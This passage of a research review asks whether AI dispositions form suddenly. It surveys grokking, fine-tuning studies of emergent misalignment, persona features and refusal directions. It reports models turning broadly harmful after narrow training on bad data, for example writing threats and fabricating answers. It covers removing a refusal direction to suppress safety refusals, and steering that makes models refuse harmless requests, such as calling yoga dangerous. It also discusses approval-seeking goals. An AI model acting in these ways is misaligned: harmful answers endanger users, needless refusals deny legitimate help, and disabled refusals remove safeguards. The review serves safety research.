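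Sivasankar also tried to detect organization inside the networks before they generalized, and found that the result depended on the order in which one lists the possible answers. A multiplicative order lists them as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 come in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying numbers in this list amounts to adding their positions, counted from zero. The number 3 is at position 1 and 2 is at position 2, so their product, 6, is at position 3. Sivasankar listed each network's possible answers in a multiplicative order, in ordinary counting order and in random orders, and measured how far the neurons agreed on one pattern in each. Agreement crossed a fixed threshold first in the multiplicative order in all 60 multiplication networks. Part of that lead came from a higher starting level, but when Sivasankar required an equal rise in every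 order, the multiplicative order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each modulus.

In most of these networks, the neurons came to agree during the plateau, while accuracy on unseen examples was still poor. Someone using the wrong order would often have noticed nothing until later. Even the right order was of little use for predicting when a network would generalize, because that was only weakly related to when its neurons agreed (a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be perfect). An earlier version of the paper claimed that such agreement caused grokking and predicted it early, but Sivasankar has withdrawn both claims.

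These results fit the earlier point that when several rules fit the data almost equally well, it is harder to predict which one the model will learn, but the model still learns it suddenly. The exception is the runs Qin and colleagues describe, in which the data are so evenly balanced that the model keeps shifting between rules. A chatbot trained on comparisons that favor encouragement in some conversations and candor in others might also keep shifting between the two, in which case it would never suddenly settle on either.

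Developers would have to test a single model's saved checkpoints on inputs where the candidate rules disagree to tell these cases apart. Murty and colleagues could write test sentences of this kind because they already knew both rules, and Langosco and colleagues only had to move a coin. For a chatbot, someone has to think of "win approval" as an alternative to "be encouraging" before they can write a test that distinguishes the two.

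## Fine-tuning experiments that follow a disposition step by step

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A run may take only tens or hundreds of steps, so researchers can save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) every few steps and test each one. This makes fine-tuning the easiest way to watch a broad disposition appear. Whether the disposition seems to appear suddenly depends partly on how researchers score the model's answers.

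### How an even slide can look like a jump

In many of these experiments, a second language model rates each answer from 0 (totally at odds with human values) to 100 (fully in line with them). The researchers report the share of answers rated below a threshold, often 30. Suppose the average rating falls at a constant rate from 60 to 20 during training, and individual ratings form a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 10.

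| Average rating | Share of answers below 30 |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |

The share rises by 16 points in the first half of the slide and by 68 in the second. On a graph this looks like a period of little change followed by a sudden jump, though the model changed at the same pace throughout. The jump looks more sudden when there is less scatter. With a standard deviation of 3, the share climbs from 10% to 90% while the average falls by less than 8 points, about a fifth of the slide.

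Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring can make abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, its chance of getting the whole answer right is about p⁵. As p rises in even steps from 50% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 0.5. When they rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how many symbols were wrong, the jumps became smooth improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps.

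Critics have found jumps that remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Even the probability that a model gave to the right answer, a continuous measure, began to rise only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a small language model, each with a differently randomized last layer, and trained them further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies fell into two groups, one that learned the multiple-choice format and one that never did. The two groups remained distinct when measured by a continuous loss. According to Zhao and colleagues, each model either has a capability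 or lacks it, but the chance of learning it changes gradually with the model's size.

An average can hide a real division in a model's answers, just as a cutoff can make one appear where none exists. A mean rating of 50 could come from a model whose answers are all mediocre, or from one that scores 90 on half its answers and 10 on the rest. With the scatter used above, about 2% of the mediocre model's answers fall below 30, compared with half of the divided model's. The divided model would be much more worrying because it would seem to be switching between two characters. Readers can tell the two apart only if researchers publish the full spread of ratings at each checkpoint. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks before anyone claims a sudden change, including varying the prompts, separating easy test items from hard ones, and looking for an internal quantity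 that changes before the visible jump.

Changing the cutoff can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) rescored 75 pairs of runs with cutoffs from 20 to 40. At every cutoff, at least 96% of the pairs showed a drop in misaligned answers, but the average drop grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points. Experimenters also discard answers that the judge considers incoherent, commonly those rated below 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the reported rate depends on both cutoffs. If a model becomes less coherent as it becomes less aligned, the coherence cutoff removes some of its worst answers just as the change is happening.

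### A cautious scientist

In *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, Amaral and Aschheim (2025) make the claim closest to sudden consolidation that anyone has tested by fine-tuning. They compare today's language models to children, who imitate readily and take on any role. They suggest that more capable models will go through something like adolescence, after which their goals, preferences and refusals become stable and hard to change from outside. Developers could cause this deliberately, but it might also happen by itself as models grow. Amaral and Aschheim cite grokking as one reason to expect a threshold instead of smooth change.

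To find out whether an identity forms gradually or sharply, they fine-tuned four models on a small dataset for a persona called the "Cautious Scientist". At each checkpoint they measured how far the model's internal activity had moved along a persona direction (a direction that goes with a character trait), how steady its refusals were, and how well it did on a multiple-choice test of reasoning. They scored the steadiness of refusals as

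RE = 1 − 2 · average of |p_s − p̄|

where p_s is the probability that the model refuses under a particular steering prompt s, and p̄ is the mean of those probabilities over all the prompts. RE stands for "refusal elasticity", though a higher score means that steering affects the refusals less.

If a model refuses 90% of the time under two steering prompts and 10% of the time under two others, each probability is 0.4 away from the mean of 0.5, so RE is 0.2. If training made the model refuse 90% of the time under all four, RE would be 1. But a model that never refuses also scores 1, because its refusal rate doesn't vary either. RE measures how uniform the refusal rate is across prompts, so it can rise whether the model becomes more cautious, less cautious or neither.

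| Model | Checkpoints | What happened to RE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | 18 | rose from about 47% to 64% within 20 steps, then fell back towards its starting level by step 75 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 19 | peaked, collapsed and partly recovered |
| Llama, 3 billion | 15 | rose from about 17% to over 80% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5 | rose and then held steady |

Amaral and Aschheim conclude that the change is rapid and not a smooth drift, but the evidence for this is thin. Gemma's rise took up to 20 of 75 steps, about a quarter of the run, which is a larger share than the cleanup phase took in Nanda and colleagues' addition network. The typical gap between one prompt's refusal rate and the average shrank from 27 percentage points to 18. The steepest rise, in the 3-billion-parameter model, came with a burst of disclaimers, which Amaral and Aschheim acknowledge explains part of it.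 That model's internal activity hardly moved along the persona direction. The 8-billion-parameter model had five checkpoints, too few to tell whether it changed sharply. Its weights were also stored at low precision to fit the available hardware, which may have made training less stable.

This probably wasn't consolidation, even by the paper's definition. A locked-in model should resist steering, have stable internal features, and be hard to change back. If it routes its work through specialized parts, the routing should also be stable. Gemma moved back towards its earlier score while training on the persona data continued, without any training aimed at reversing the change. The paper also proposes testing for abruptness by checking whether a curve with a break fits the data better than a smooth one, but it reports only trends and correlations. The experiment shows that a persona can alter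 refusals within a few dozen steps, but not whether the persona would survive equally brief training on something else.

### Harmful advice, safe advice, harmful advice again

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated the training data to test how well a new disposition lasts. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model trained on harmful answers in one narrow field begins to give harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. By their account, Betley and colleagues had found in 2025 that training on insecure code could have this effect, and Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition between the aligned and misaligned states. Such a transition would be a good candidate for sudden consolidation, because a model trained only on reckless financial tips apparently acquires a general disposition to give harmful answers.

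Rao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model with about 14 billion weights. They collected 6,000 questions about finance, each with one risky answer and one safe one. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights whose rank limits how much it can change the model. Some runs had a harmful phase, then a safe phase, then another harmful phase, while others began and ended with a safe phase. They then asked the model eight innocent questions, 50 times each, and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge rated it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

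In the first harmful phase, the share of misaligned answers rose sharply. When the safe phase began, the share fell steeply within 40 training examples. In the runs with the smallest adapter, the model then stayed aligned throughout the second harmful phase. This result resembles lock-in, since the safe disposition formed quickly and then resisted training that had overturned it before.

The safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After the researchers shortened them to match, the second harmful phase could misalign the model again, and the rapid return to good behavior largely disappeared. A difference in the training data that has nothing to do with values had therefore made a disposition look both sudden and permanent. The researchers don't establish why length matters. One possibility is that longer answers contain more text to learn from, so 40 safe examples provided more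 training than 40 harmful ones.

They also looked for the transition in the adapter's weights. At each point in training, they compared the direction the weights had moved over the previous five steps with the direction they moved over the next five. On their scale, a straight path scores −1 and a complete reversal scores +1. The score spiked around step 200 of the first harmful phase, but the spike didn't coincide with the change in behavior. In later phases, the score rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. This is evidence against one internal signature in one model and one dataset, but another measure could still detect a transition.

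The behavioral evidence also has weaknesses. With 400 answers per test, a misaligned share of 20% has a margin of error of about four points, and more if answers to the same question resemble each other. Rao and colleagues say that alignment has no smooth, calibrated measure, but their judge rated answers from 0 to 100. Plotting the average rating, or better, the full distribution, would help show how much of the initial spike comes from the cutoff at 30.

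They also ran a standard test in which users make harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. The model had started giving bad answers to innocent questions, but its handling of harmful requests had barely changed. A single malicious goal would presumably have affected both, so this result is some evidence that a unified goal had not formed.

### When the change comes

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) followed the timing in a much wider range of models. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion weights on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote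 a threat at gunpoint.

Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. In the seven runs with clear misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which they looked no more misaligned than the copies trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in misalignment stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein say the original study of emergent misalignment compared it to grokking, and they consider their checkpoints empirical support for that comparison.

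The order of events resembles grokking, because the models first learned the narrow task of writing insecure code and later began answering unrelated questions badly. But they saw each of the 5,400 coding examples only once, so they couldn't have memorized the set before finding a rule for it. The later change also didn't make them better at anything the training rewarded. A better parallel is the grammar experiment of Murty and colleagues, in which networks already handled familiar sentences well and later changed how they treated unfamiliar ones.

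Part of the delay may also come from how Schreiber and Goldstein defined it. They called a checkpoint safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the secure copy. A small difference can easily fall short of significance, so a model that got steadily worse from the first step would still appear to have a safe period.

The delay was shorter when the training data were closer to the test. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models in the comparison became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. A test with questions about human safety overlaps with medical advice far more than with code. Different kinds of bad behavior also did not always appear together. Of the 15 cases with some damage, only five showed both general misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. In one run, truthfulness began to fall before the model made any progress on the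 coding task.

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar pattern by tracking a small model more finely. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on misaligned medical or mathematical answers and scored it every two steps on two traits, fabrication and wanting to cause harm ("evil"). In the medical runs, fabrication began rising at step 2, but evil only at steps 14 to 16 (3 to 4% of the way through training). By step 20, evil had reached 31 out of 100 with mildly bad data and 47 with strongly bad data. In the mathematical runs, fabrication also rose, but evil stayed below 1.

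That is the best evidence here for an abrupt change in a disposition. The scores were averages over the judge's probabilities and didn't depend on a threshold, so the opening objection doesn't apply. They rose by 30 points or more within a few steps, which is fast in a run of several hundred. But the rise came almost at the start, with no long period beforehand in which the model looked finished, and the two traits rose separately. Park and colleagues recommend watching for invention as an early warning, and say it leads evil by 18 to 22 checkpoints. That is 36 to 44 steps, but the onsets they list are only 12 to 14 steps apart, so the lead must refer to some later point on the curves.

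Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, plotted misalignment against training loss instead of time. In most of their runs, misalignment grew smoothly as the loss fell. A change that is gradual relative to loss can still look sudden when plotted against training steps, because the loss often falls quickly at the start and then levels off. They also tried many learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fit the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned, and no run did so to a meaningful degree. At least in their set-up, broad misalignment came with learning the data, and they found no second solution that a model might have switched to.

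### A small dose of bad data

Researchers can also compare models trained on increasing shares of harmful data, instead of checkpoints from a single training run. An exploratory experiment with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters mixed bad medical advice into good advice at shares of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100%. At each share, the experimenter measured how far the model's internal activity had moved from that of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activity moved 28% as far as it did with bad advice alone, and with 10% it moved 45% as far. Judges noticed almost nothing in the answers until all the advice was bad. After a search for more revealing questions, a change in the answers was detectable at 50%.

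Counting only the answers that fall below a cutoff could produce much of this gap, so the result may not resemble the addition network, where a circuit grew for thousands of steps while test accuracy stayed flat. If the average rating in the opening example moved 28% of the way from 60 to 20, it would be at about 49, and only 3% of answers would fall below 30. At 45% of the way, the share would be about 12%. The model's behavior might therefore have shifted in step with its activity, even though most answers had not yet crossed the cutoff. The measure of activity also records how far it moved but not in which direction, so some of the early movement may have little to do with misalignment. The experimenter used a small computing budget and calls the conclusions exploratory.

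*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that a model trained on a random 5% of a set of harmful advice could become slightly more misaligned than one trained on the whole set. This probably doesn't contradict the Llama experiment, because all of the examples in the 5% were harmful, whereas 95% of the examples in the Llama experiment pulled the other way. A model apparently needs fairly few harmful examples to become misaligned if no other examples contradict them. Developers usually have a noisy mixture, which would weaken the effect considerably.

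More openly harmful training data doesn't necessarily cause more broad misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) ranked four datasets by how openly harmful their answers were and trained Qwen2.5 models on each. Insecure code, the least openly harmful, produced hardly any broad misalignment. Bad medical advice produced 21.7%, risky financial advice 13.9%, and extreme-sports advice, the most openly harmful, only 6.4%. The paper suggests that the effect depends on how close a dataset's natural solution lies to broad misalignment in the model before fine-tuning. If so, the outcome depends a great deal on what the model already contained.

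### Choosing a character or forming one

Before fine-tuning, a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of fiction, argument and bad advice, and it can write a convincing villain on request. When a few hundred examples make it behave like a villain, fine-tuning may have selected a character that the model could already play. The argument from grokking is about how a goal first forms, and the fast selection of an existing character is weak evidence of how long that took.

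Several results point towards selection. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). They take this to suggest that fine-tuning reduces existing alignment and creates nothing new, but add that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Park and colleagues suspect that the base model can already make things up and that safety training only suppresses this capacity, though they expect malice to be harder to bring out. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards, and explained 20 to 50% of the variation.

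The small size of the change supports the same conclusion. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two lists of numbers. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Rao and colleagues got broad misalignment from a single adapter of this kind. So few numbers seem unlikely to contain a new way of pursuing goals, but they could well amplify something that the other 14 billion weights already encode.

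The fine-tuning result most favorable to the grokking comparison also fits this interpretation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can learn to give harmful answers only in the field it was trained on, but that the general solution, being harmful everywhere, is more stable and more efficient. Varma and colleagues derived the same preference for efficient general solutions in their work on addition, and here it applies to two rules that fit the same training data. But which solution is efficient for a fine-tuned model depends on what pretraining has already built. Orthonormal's argument did not explain how training would build a complex optimizer piece by piece, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model in which any such machinery is already in place.

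Someone who believes in sudden consolidation could reply that a pretrained model already contains many loose characters, and that consolidation only requires one of them to take over for good. On that view, the fine-tuning experiments are directly relevant, but they support the speed of consolidation better than its permanence or unity. The characters in Rao and colleagues' model could be swapped back and forth once the answers had equal lengths, and traits appeared at different times and in different combinations. None of these tests checked for a goal in the sense used here. A sentence about revenge doesn't show what outcome the model would pursue. The models also learned by imitating written answers rather than through the reinforcement learning that developers use in production, where pursuing an outcome can be rewarded.

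To watch a trait form, researchers would have to start from a model that lacks it. They could, for example, remove villains and malicious advice from the pretraining text as far as possible, then fine-tune the model on reckless medical answers. If the recklessness no longer spread to unrelated questions, or spread only after far more training, that would mean it spreads quickly in ordinary models because of what they learned in pretraining. If it spread just as fast, that would mean a new disposition can form within a few dozen steps.

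## Whether broad dispositions have a compact internal mechanism

If a few hundred examples can bring out a character that a language model could already play, something inside the model must represent that character. It could be one compact part, like the addition circuit, or a large collection of habits that usually act together. Researchers have found small parts of language models that control broad dispositions, but those parts don't compute what to do in the way the addition circuit computes a sum.

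### The standard set by addition

A clean circuit for a disposition would have to be a part of the model that researchers can locate, either in the weights or in the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer). It would have to be necessary, so that the behavior stops when they remove it, and sufficient, so that the behavior survives when they remove everything else. Someone who understands the circuit should also be able to predict what the model will do with an input nobody has tried.

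The addition network meets this standard. Nanda and colleagues used deletion tests to show that its circuit was both necessary and sufficient. The sum of cosines gives the score of every candidate answer, even for addition problems the network never trained on.

Such a circuit can still be spread over many components. Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, compared copies of a small transformer saved before and after it generalized on addition modulo 47. Yang switched off components by replacing their outputs with their averages, then measured how much information about the right answer the network lost. Because components depend on each other, Yang averaged each one's contribution over every order in which they could be switched back on. Suppose attention alone gives 1 bit of information, the MLPs (the layers that process each position separately) give none alone, and the two together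 give 3. Attention adds 1 bit if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so it gets credit for 2 bits and the MLPs for 1.

When the networks generalized, the number embeddings contributed 0.99 more bits per unseen example, attention 1.01 more and the MLPs 0.85 more. These figures subtract the change in control networks that had too little data to generalize. All three contributions rose in each of the 12 runs. Attention already contributed more than the MLPs to the memorized answers in every run, contrary to an earlier account which predicted that MLPs would store those answers and attention would then take over. No single attention head dominated, and the largest made about 21% of the heads' total contribution. The change was in the code that the components used. Waves at a few frequencies accounted for 67 to 92% of the relative gain in the first layer's attention, depending on how Yang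 replaced the missing activations.

So even in the textbook case, the model didn't generalize by switching from one module to another. If a goal also formed without such a switch, researchers watching for a new component to become active would miss it. To detect it, they would have to know what code to look for.

### Finding a direction and testing it

Researchers usually start looking for a trait's internal mechanism in a language model by running the model on two sets of text, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction in activation space. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to compute a persona vector this way from only a plain-language description of the trait.

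Any two sets of text have some difference in their averages, so finding a direction proves little. Researchers then test it by steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, and by ablation, which removes whatever part of the activations lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

Here x is the activation and r is the direction, scaled to length 1. In a toy model with two activations, let x = (4, 3) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Then x · r is 4.8, and ablation leaves (1.12, −0.84), which has no component along r. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, so removing one direction leaves nearly everything else unchanged.

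The best-known result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, removing one direction from its activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, with little effect on other abilities. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga and described yoga as potentially dangerous.

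In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of broad misbehavior after narrow fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's activations down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

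In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search in four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and it returned misaligned models nearly to their original rate of misaligned answers. The team searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the view that fine-tuning amplifies characters from pretraining.

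A chatbot's default helpful persona may also correspond to a direction in the model's activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the persona to one, but calls the model's position on it "somewhat fragile" because ordinary conversations can shift that position. A compact representation therefore doesn't guarantee a stable disposition.

Some evidence of compactness also comes from the weights. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), the weights behind different kinds of harmful response overlap considerably with each other, but much less with the weights behind answers to trivia questions. The paper suggests that alignment training first teaches a model to refuse and later compresses the parts that produce harmful responses into a small set of weights. That would be a kind of consolidation, but we can't infer from the order of the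 two steps how quickly either happens.

### More than one kind of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, for example when a question is incomplete or assumes they have a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories.

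Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often models refused. The choice of direction mainly changed how they phrased the refusal. Joad and colleagues found a shared core of features and others specific to particular kinds of refusal. The cosines between the directions are poor evidence for the core, because most categories shared one set of harmless prompts for comparison. If three averages differ from a common center by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, subtracting one of them from the other two gives directions with a cosine of exactly 0.5. The ablation results are better evidence, since removing one direction suppressed several kinds of safety refusal at once.

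*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes work that further complicates the case for a compact mechanism. One team found families of directions that can each control refusal. Another separated a direction for recognizing harm from the one for refusing, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when its refusal is suppressed.

Steering also changes behaviors it does not target. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviors in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. For 15 to 20 of the behaviors, depending on the model, they could not find a direction that steered reliably. Steering any of the others changed 22 to 33 further behaviors on average. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Some pairs of behaviors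 affected each other asymmetrically. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

Another of their results shows that the behaviors share parts, which could support the case for compact mechanisms. A single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in the effects of steering. But a part that makes answers longer is a poor candidate for a goal.

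The directions also depend on how researchers look for them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed them from the same data with seven styles of prompt. The directions had similar average effects, but the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, and the effect varied widely across inputs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a direction that usually strengthened a behavior weakened it on some inputs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works more consistently when the two sets of activations are well separated. A trait without such a separation may have no single direction.

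*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente) proposes a rival explanation, in which the model loses some of its ability to keep characters apart. Four large models answered a questionnaire about morality while playing various roles. After training on insecure code, their consistency within a role fell by 65% on average. When the fine-tuned models played no role, their answers bunched near the top of the scale, unlike those of the original models playing toxic characters. This evidence is only behavioral, and a model could have both an amplified villainous character and a damaged ability to play roles. But it casts doubt on the idea that fine-tuning simply selects one intact character.

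### Control without an algorithm

A direction that controls a trait is only part of the computation that determines what a model does. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize that the request is harmful and then write a suitable reply. The refusal direction seems to carry the result of that judgment to the parts of the model that act on it. Adding the direction bypasses the judgment, which is why the model described yoga as dangerous. The connection between these parts can be compact even if the parts consist of thousands of unrelated habits.

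Refusal directions therefore meet only part of the standard. Researchers can locate them, and removing them stops many refusals. But a refusal direction is sufficient only in a weak sense, because the rest of the model still has to recognize requests and write replies. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, deleted everything else from the addition network's output. Knowing the direction also isn't enough to predict whether the model will refuse a new borderline request.

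The persona features have the same limitation. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, which steering with a sarcasm feature did. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features produce behavior, and suggest that explaining it may require studying the model's circuits.

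Language models don't always learn a compact algorithm even when one exists. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes their arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". The paper sorts neurons by simple rules, such as raising the probability of answers in a certain range or with certain digits. In an invented example, 40 + 37, one neuron might raise the probability of answers between 70 and 80, and another of answers that end in 7. Neither adds the numbers, but only 77 fits both rules. If a large model can add by combining rules of thumb, it could also flatter that way, since flattery has no exact rule for training to find.

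Heuristics also remove one reason to expect an abrupt change, because each one helps on its own. A neuron that narrows the answer to between 70 and 80 lowers the loss even before any neuron identifies the last digit.

### Goals as parts and goals as summaries

Whether a goal needs a compact mechanism depends partly on what a goal is. Belrose and Pope (2024) distinguish two views in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Goal realism treats a goal as a distinct thing inside a system that explains its behavior. The goal slot, which Carlsmith found in other people's analyses, is one version of this view. Goal reductionism treats talk of goals as a way to summarize patterns of behavior. On that view, an AI learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and people may find it convenient to describe them as one goal.

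Belrose and Pope, who are reductionists, argue that a separate goal slot would be inefficient, because a planner able to pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current one. They also doubt that an explicit objective would control a system's behavior even if the system had one. Their example is a hospital system that uses a language model to write several surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Its behavior depends on both the objective and the plans the language model tends to write. If it searches through enough plans, it may pick one that its lawsuit predictor wrongly rates as low-risk, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating.

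Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Where most black dots are flies, both aims feed the frog equally well. They reply that nothing inside the frog has to settle the question, and that a system is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters if it behaves correctly in the situations it is likely to meet. This reply is weakest in situations nobody expected. The agent that ran past the coin had behaved correctly throughout training, but once the coin moved, it mattered which of the near-equivalent descriptions of its aim fitted best.

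The two views suggest different timing, though neither makes a firm prediction. If a goal is a slot joined to a planner, neither part does much without the other, so we might expect a long plateau followed by a fast rise. Once both parts exist, changing the contents of the slot could change behavior in many situations at once. If a goal is a summary of habits, the habits can appear at different times, and the description "wants approval" would gradually fit the model better. An observer who applied the description only above some cutoff would still see a jump. A real jump is also possible on this reductionist view if many habits come to depend on the same part.

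The persona results don't clearly support either view. One feature can change many behaviors, which is more unity than you'd expect from a loose set of habits. But a persona is a way of behaving that need not specify an outcome to pursue. A more direct test would look for a model's representation of an outcome, replace it with another, and check whether the model then finds suitable means to the new outcome in unfamiliar situations. A goal slot would make this possible. With a bundle of habits, the model's behavior would probably change in some situations but not others.

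### What a shared trait costs

A defender of the grokking comparison could accept all this and reply that a shared trait representation is the simple general solution. A model that raises its activity along one "flattery" direction doesn't need separate habits for poems, business plans and medical questions. The direction would correspond to the addition circuit, and the separate habits to the memorized answers.

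Traits do spread in a regular way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe or flattering answers in one field and tested them in others. The rates followed a simple relation:

Φ⁻¹(rate in another field) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α is −1, β is 0.63, and 84% of a model's answers in the trained field are unsafe, the formula gives −0.37 for the other field, which converts back to about 36%. For each pair of fields, models of different families and sizes fell close to the same line. With flattery, α was near 0 and β near 1, so a model that learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about as often on money or sports. This is good evidence that flattery behaves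 as one disposition, at least in answers to similar kinds of questions.

Other work links this spread to shared representations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that what a model learned in one context spread more widely when earlier training had brought that context's persona vector closer to the default one. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in similar directions on training questions and on unrelated test questions.

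The reply also requires the shared representation to be efficient in terms of weight size, which is the kind of efficiency that matters for grokking. The claim that the general solution is more efficient comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Zhang and colleagues cite that result but did not measure efficiency themselves. Mukherjee and colleagues came closest to an independent check by varying the strength of weight decay and the rank of the LoRA adapter. If small weights favored the general solution, you might expect stronger weight decay to make a trait spread further for the same amount of learning in its own field. But β changed by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers had a larger effect, lowering β by a median of 0.28 in one model.

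This is weaker evidence against the reply than it looks. In the theory of circuit efficiency, changing the strength of weight decay doesn't change which circuit prevails. In ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, weight decay also pulls them towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, so it doesn't directly penalize the change from those values. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that weight decay is associated with representations that are easier to separate linearly and with simpler attention matrices. That might favor compact traits, but the paper doesn't compare the penalty on a trait with the penalty on the habits it would replace.

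A narrower solution can exist even when ordinary training doesn't find it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) added a penalty on drift along a trait's direction during fine-tuning and compared it with a general penalty on changes in the model's output.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| Penalty on trait drift | 6.5% | 99.9% |
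| General penalty, medium | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| General penalty, strong | 9.9% | 91.1% |

The model could therefore learn the task almost perfectly without most of the broad trait. Ordinary training evidently tends to produce the broad solution here, as the efficiency argument predicts, but it could do so for other reasons. The trait direction might be the easiest thing to change from where training starts, regardless of how large the final weights need to be.

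Even a good measurement of fine-tuning would not show how large the weights must be to build the representation during pretraining. Researchers could estimate this by training small language models from scratch on text in which a trait appears across many fields. They could then compare the size of the weights, at equal loss, between models that share one representation across fields and models forced to keep the fields separate.

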